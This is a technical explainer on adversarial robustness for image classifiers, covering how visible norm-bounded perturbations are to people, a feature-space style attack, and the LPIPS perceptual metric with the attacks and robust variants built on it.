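The rule is certain to hold for limits below half a brightness level (0.5/255), because rounding to an ordinary image file restores the original exactly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* traces the original choice of L∞ to digital devices' insensitivity to such small changes, and calls the choice reasonable but arbitrary.

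Norms also make it possible to prove that a test will recognise certain altered images. For example, a company may want to recognise slightly altered copies of listed images while storing only short fingerprints of the originals. Perceptual hashing gives similar fingerprints to images that look alike, but only with some probability, and attackers exploit the exceptions. Asghar and colleagues built a fingerprint based on L1 distance instead. Their test always reports a match if the total increase and the total decrease in pixel values both stay under set limits. Someone could still evade it by shifting a detailed image slightly, because that can push the pixel changes past those limits.

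The same limitation applies to defences with a proven norm bound. Xu, Tao and colleagues tested one on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy was 30.7% under L∞ PGD and 0% under an attack that changes an image's style.

### How visible are the usual budgets?

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) showed people a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then a second picture for one second. Participants said whether the two pictures were the same or different. The study collected 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Participants called 4.1% of the identical pairs different.

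The table gives the share of pairs that participants called different for five attacks, each at three budgets.

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8/255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG (changes compression coefficients) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv (warps the image) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (changes colours) | 14% | 42% | 75% |

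At 2/255, the L∞ attack was barely more noticeable than no change. But at 8/255, a budget many papers treat as imperceptible, people saw a difference in 39% of pairs.

L2 distance is a fair guide to visibility when we compare only the first two attacks. If the images had the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the three L∞ budgets allow L2 distances of up to 3.0, 6.1 and 12.2, not far from the L2 budgets for changes that people noticed about as often. But L2 distance fails as a guide across different kinds of attack. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured the images from all five attacks, distances in the pixel norms differed vastly between changes that people noticed about equally often. They also cite a 2018 perceptual study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, which found that norm limits are a poor approximation of what people can see.

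### An attack on style

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack that defeated the proven defence. The attack changes colours, textures and outlines instead of adding a small perturbation to the pixels.

1. Pass the image through the first layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier. The output is a set of channels, each a grid of activations.
2. Multiply each channel's mean and its spread by factors chosen to make the target model fail. For untargeted attacks, each factor lies between 1/1.5 and 1.5.
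3. Turn the altered channels back into an image with a decoder, a network trained for that purpose.

Xu and colleagues compared this style attack with L∞ PGD on adversarially trained models. They measured L2 displacement in pixels and in VGG-19 features, which are not those of the attacked model. They also passed images through the decoder without attacking them.

| Model | Pixels: PGD | Pixels: decoder only | Pixels: style attack | Features: PGD | Features: decoder only | Features: style attack |
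|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.04 | 1.05 | 2.01 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on PGD images | 1.51 | 1.85 | 4.08 | 41.7 | 25.1 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained with TRADES | 1.47 | 1.85 | 4.72 | 37.9 | 25.2 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 19.5 | 45.0 | 69.1 | 375 | 193 | 283 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 9.24 | 44.7 | 54.9 | 227 | 214 | 236 |

(TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.)

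The style attack moved the pixels two to six times as far as PGD did, but it moved the features about equally far, between 0.75 and 1.23 times the PGD distance. Like human perception, feature distance seems to be less sensitive to changes in style than pixel distance is.

However, the way they measured feature distance partly builds in this result. Before comparing two images, they subtract each channel's mean and divide by its spread, and these are exactly the properties that the style attack changes. If a channel $B$ has mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the attack multiplies them by $a$ and $b$, the new channel is $B' = b(B - \mu) + a\mu$. Its normalised version is

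$$\frac{B' - a\mu}{b\sigma} = \frac{b(B-\mu)}{b\sigma} = \frac{B - \mu}{\sigma},$$

the same as before the attack. With a perfect decoder, the style attack's feature displacement would therefore be zero, however much it changed the image. The displacements in the table arise because the decoded image doesn't reproduce the intended features exactly. On the first CIFAR-10 model, the decoder alone accounts for a displacement of 25.1.

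The decoder also shows that features can move far without reducing accuracy. In the untargeted ImageNet test, it moved the features 214 units and the model's accuracy was 54%, slightly above the 51% on unaltered images. PGD moved them 227 units and cut accuracy to 12.5%. Because the distances are nearly equal, the direction of movement must account for most of the difference in accuracy.

#### Targeted and untargeted PGD

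The ImageNet measurements contain another disagreement between norms. Targeted PGD moved the features further than untargeted PGD in L2, but less far in L∞.

| Attack on ImageNet | Pixel L∞ | Pixel L2 | Feature L∞ | Feature L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, targeted | 0.06 | 19.5 | 12.1 | 375 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.03 | 9.24 | 16.9 | 227 |
| Decoder only, targeted test | 0.87 | 45.0 | 8.3 | 193 |
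| Decoder only, untargeted test | 0.88 | 44.7 | 15.2 | 214 |

The targeted attack moved the pixels twice as far, which probably explains its larger L2 displacement in the features. Its smaller L∞ displacement is only weak evidence that targeted attacks spread the change over more activations. The decoder rows show a similar L∞ gap even though those images contain no attack, so the two tests probably used different images or settings.

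#### What people preferred

Xu and colleagues also ran a human study with 110 participants. In each trial, participants saw an original image and its style-attacked version for three seconds and picked the more realistic one. They picked the attacked version 41.9% of the time, averaged over several attack strengths, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell which image was the original.

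In a direct comparison with PGD on an ImageNet model, 60% of participants preferred the PGD images and 40% the style-attacked ones. The style attack fooled the model more often, 88% of the time against 58% for PGD. Only 33% and 20% of participants preferred the images from two earlier attacks on colour and texture to the style-attacked ones.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the style attack is largely imperceptible, but they tested whether the images looked realistic, not whether they looked different from the originals. A photograph with warmer colours may look just as realistic as the original and still look different from it. Laidlaw and colleagues asked participants whether the pictures differed, and the participants noticed the recolouring attack in 42% of pairs at its medium budget. A distance that tracks how natural an image looks may therefore not track whether people can tell it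 from the original.

### LPIPS, a feature distance meant to match human vision

Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) in 2018. It measures how far apart two images are in the features of a trained classifier, after scaling the features so that no layer dominates merely because its activations are large. Laidlaw and colleagues use this version:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
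2. At each position in each layer, scale the vector of channel activations to length 1.
3. Divide layer $l$ by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are its width and height, so that layers with more positions don't count for more.
4. Join all the layers into one long vector $\phi$ and take the L2 distance.

With $\hat g_l(x)$ for the scaled activations at layer $l$, the formula is

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2, \qquad \phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \dots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right).$$

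The original version of LPIPS also multiplies each channel by a weight fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out these weights because Zhang and colleagues found that LPIPS works well without them.

LPIPS is closely related to cosine distance. For two vectors of length 1, the squared L2 distance is twice the cosine distance, so

$$d(x, x')^2 = 2 \sum_{l=1}^{L} C_l,$$

where $C_l$ is the average cosine distance over all positions in layer $l$. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, LPIPS uses five layers. An LPIPS distance of 0.5 then means that the five average cosine distances add up to 0.125. If they are equal, each is 0.025, which corresponds to turning the feature vectors by about 13°.

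#### The test against human judgements

Laidlaw and colleagues compared LPIPS with the answers in their same-or-different study, using the five attacks in the table and two of their own. For each attack and budget, they correlated the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet features and almost as high with features from a trained ResNet-50.

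Even a network with random weights gave a better correlation than pixel L2, so some of the advantage must come from the structure of a convolutional network rather than from training. One plausible reason is that its units combine information from neighbouring pixels, which reduces the effect of small shifts.

The 0.94 is a correlation between averages. Averaging removes the variation between images, so LPIPS may be much worse at predicting whether people will notice a change in a particular photograph.

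### Limiting attacks by LPIPS

If LPIPS approximates human vision, an attacker can use it as the budget instead of a norm. Laidlaw and colleagues built two such attacks. Perceptual PGD (PPGD) follows the usual PGD procedure, but each step raises the loss as much as possible for a given movement in $\phi$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $J$ the Jacobian from the pixels to $\phi$, the best step to first order is proportional to

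$$(J^\top J)^{-1} g.$$

An L2 step would be proportional to $g$ itself. The extra factor shrinks the step in directions to which $\phi$ is sensitive. Suppose two values in an image have equal gradients, but $\phi$ responds five times as strongly to the second as to the first. An L2 attack changes both equally, while PPGD changes the first 25 times as much as the second.

Such steps are much harder to compute than those of ordinary PGD. PPGD approximates each step with five iterations of a solver, and must also approximate the projection. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) avoids this by subtracting a penalty from the loss whenever the image exceeds the LPIPS limit. It raises the penalty until the image stays within the limit, and projects only at the end if necessary.

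The table compares these attacks with norm-limited ones at the study's medium budgets. The success rates are for classifiers trained to resist each kind of attack.

| Attack | Budget | Pairs people called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

PPGD succeeded more often than the L2 and L∞ attacks, and people noticed it slightly less often. People noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD, although both had the same LPIPS limit. PPGD may have stayed further below that limit, or LPA may have made changes that are easier to see than others at the same LPIPS distance.

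#### Training within an LPIPS limit

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained classifiers on LPIPS-limited attacks and tested them on the five attacks from the first table, which this training had not included. On the ImageNet subset, union accuracy over all five was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training.

Much of the gain comes from the fact that warped, recoloured and noisy images whose changes people find about equally noticeable have similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate LPIPS budget covers them all. An L2 or L∞ budget large enough to include the warped images would also allow very heavy noise.

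On CIFAR-10, the better of the two LPIPS-trained models gave broader protection than the L∞-trained model, with a union accuracy of 27.8% versus 1.0%. But it was less accurate on clean images (71.6% versus 86.8%) and under L∞ attack alone (28.7% versus 49.0%).

### Can an attack fool the distance itself?

LPIPS depends on the same kind of features that PGD disturbs. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested whether this makes LPIPS unreliable. They used sets containing a reference image and two distorted versions of it. In an earlier study, people had picked the version that looked more like the reference, and Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 sets on which all five people agreed.

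They then ran PGD on the version that a metric ranked as closer, to push it away from the reference until the ranking reversed. No pixel value could change by more than about 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. They attacked L2, LPIPS, two other metrics based on neural networks (DISTS and WaDIQaM-FR), and SSIM, an older formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches.

The last column of the table combines their results to give the share of all sets that a metric ranked as people did both before and after the attack.

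| Metric | Agreed with people before the attack | Correct rankings that PGD reversed | Still agreed after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 61% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | almost 100% | 0.1% |

LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people most often on unattacked images, but pixel L2 was far more robust to attack. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation with an L2 length of $r$ can change an image's L2 distance from the reference by at most $r$, so PGD can reverse an L2 ranking only when the two versions are almost equally far from the reference. LPIPS has no comparably tight limit on how much a perturbation can change its distance.

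DISTS agreed with people nearly as often as LPIPS and resisted PGD slightly better than L2, so matching human judgement doesn't have to make a metric fragile. But changing a single pixel reversed 67% of its correct rankings, compared with 43% for L2 and 82% for LPIPS with AlexNet.

These attacks targeted the metric, whereas ordinary PGD targets a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu also found that attacks on one metric partly carry over to others. Ten steps of PGD against the AlexNet version of LPIPS reversed 19% of the VGG version's correct rankings, 13% of DISTS's and 5% of L2's. These shares may be higher than they would be for typical images, because the test used only image sets on which a warping attack had already fooled LPIPS. LPIPS measurements of ordinary PGD images are therefore probably less distorted than the 78% suggests, provided that LPIPS uses a different network from the classifier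 under attack.

#### Robust versions of LPIPS

One response is to make the metric robust through adversarial training. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) refitted the LPIPS channel weights while PGD altered one of the two distorted images in each set. On unattacked images, R-LPIPS agreed with people about as well as LPIPS did, with an average score of 69.2 against 69.8 over six kinds of distortion. When PGD altered both distorted images within an L∞ limit of 8/255, the averages fell to 62.5 for R-LPIPS and 58.7 for LPIPS, so the training recovered a bit more than a third of the agreement that LPIPS lost.

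Ghazanfari and colleagues report a much larger difference in a second test, in which they searched for perturbations within an L∞ limit of 0.05 that move the LPIPS features as far as possible. Nearly all the resulting images had LPIPS distances above 0.5, but their R-LPIPS distances stayed very small. The researchers consider the small values correct because they judge the perturbations nearly imperceptible and take 0.5 as the point at which people see a difference.

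Both assumptions are doubtful. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 is about 13/255, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed 39% of L∞ attacks at the smaller limit of 8/255. The study also found no sharp threshold at 0.5, where people noticed 9% of PPGD images and 27% of LPA images. The formula in *R-LPIPS* omits the square root and includes fitted weights, so 0.5 may not be the same distance in the two papers. R-LPIPS may understate these perturbations, even if LPIPS exaggerates them.

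The same uncertainty affects attacks limited by R-LPIPS. With a limit of 0.5, the R-LPIPS version of PPGD cut the accuracy of the better LPIPS-trained CIFAR-10 model to 4.3%, compared with 26.6% under the original PPGD. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the LPIPS-based defence is easy to break. But if R-LPIPS gives smaller values than LPIPS to the same perturbations, a limit of 0.5 allows larger perturbations, which may explain why the attack was stronger. A fair test would set the limits so that people notice both attacks equally often.
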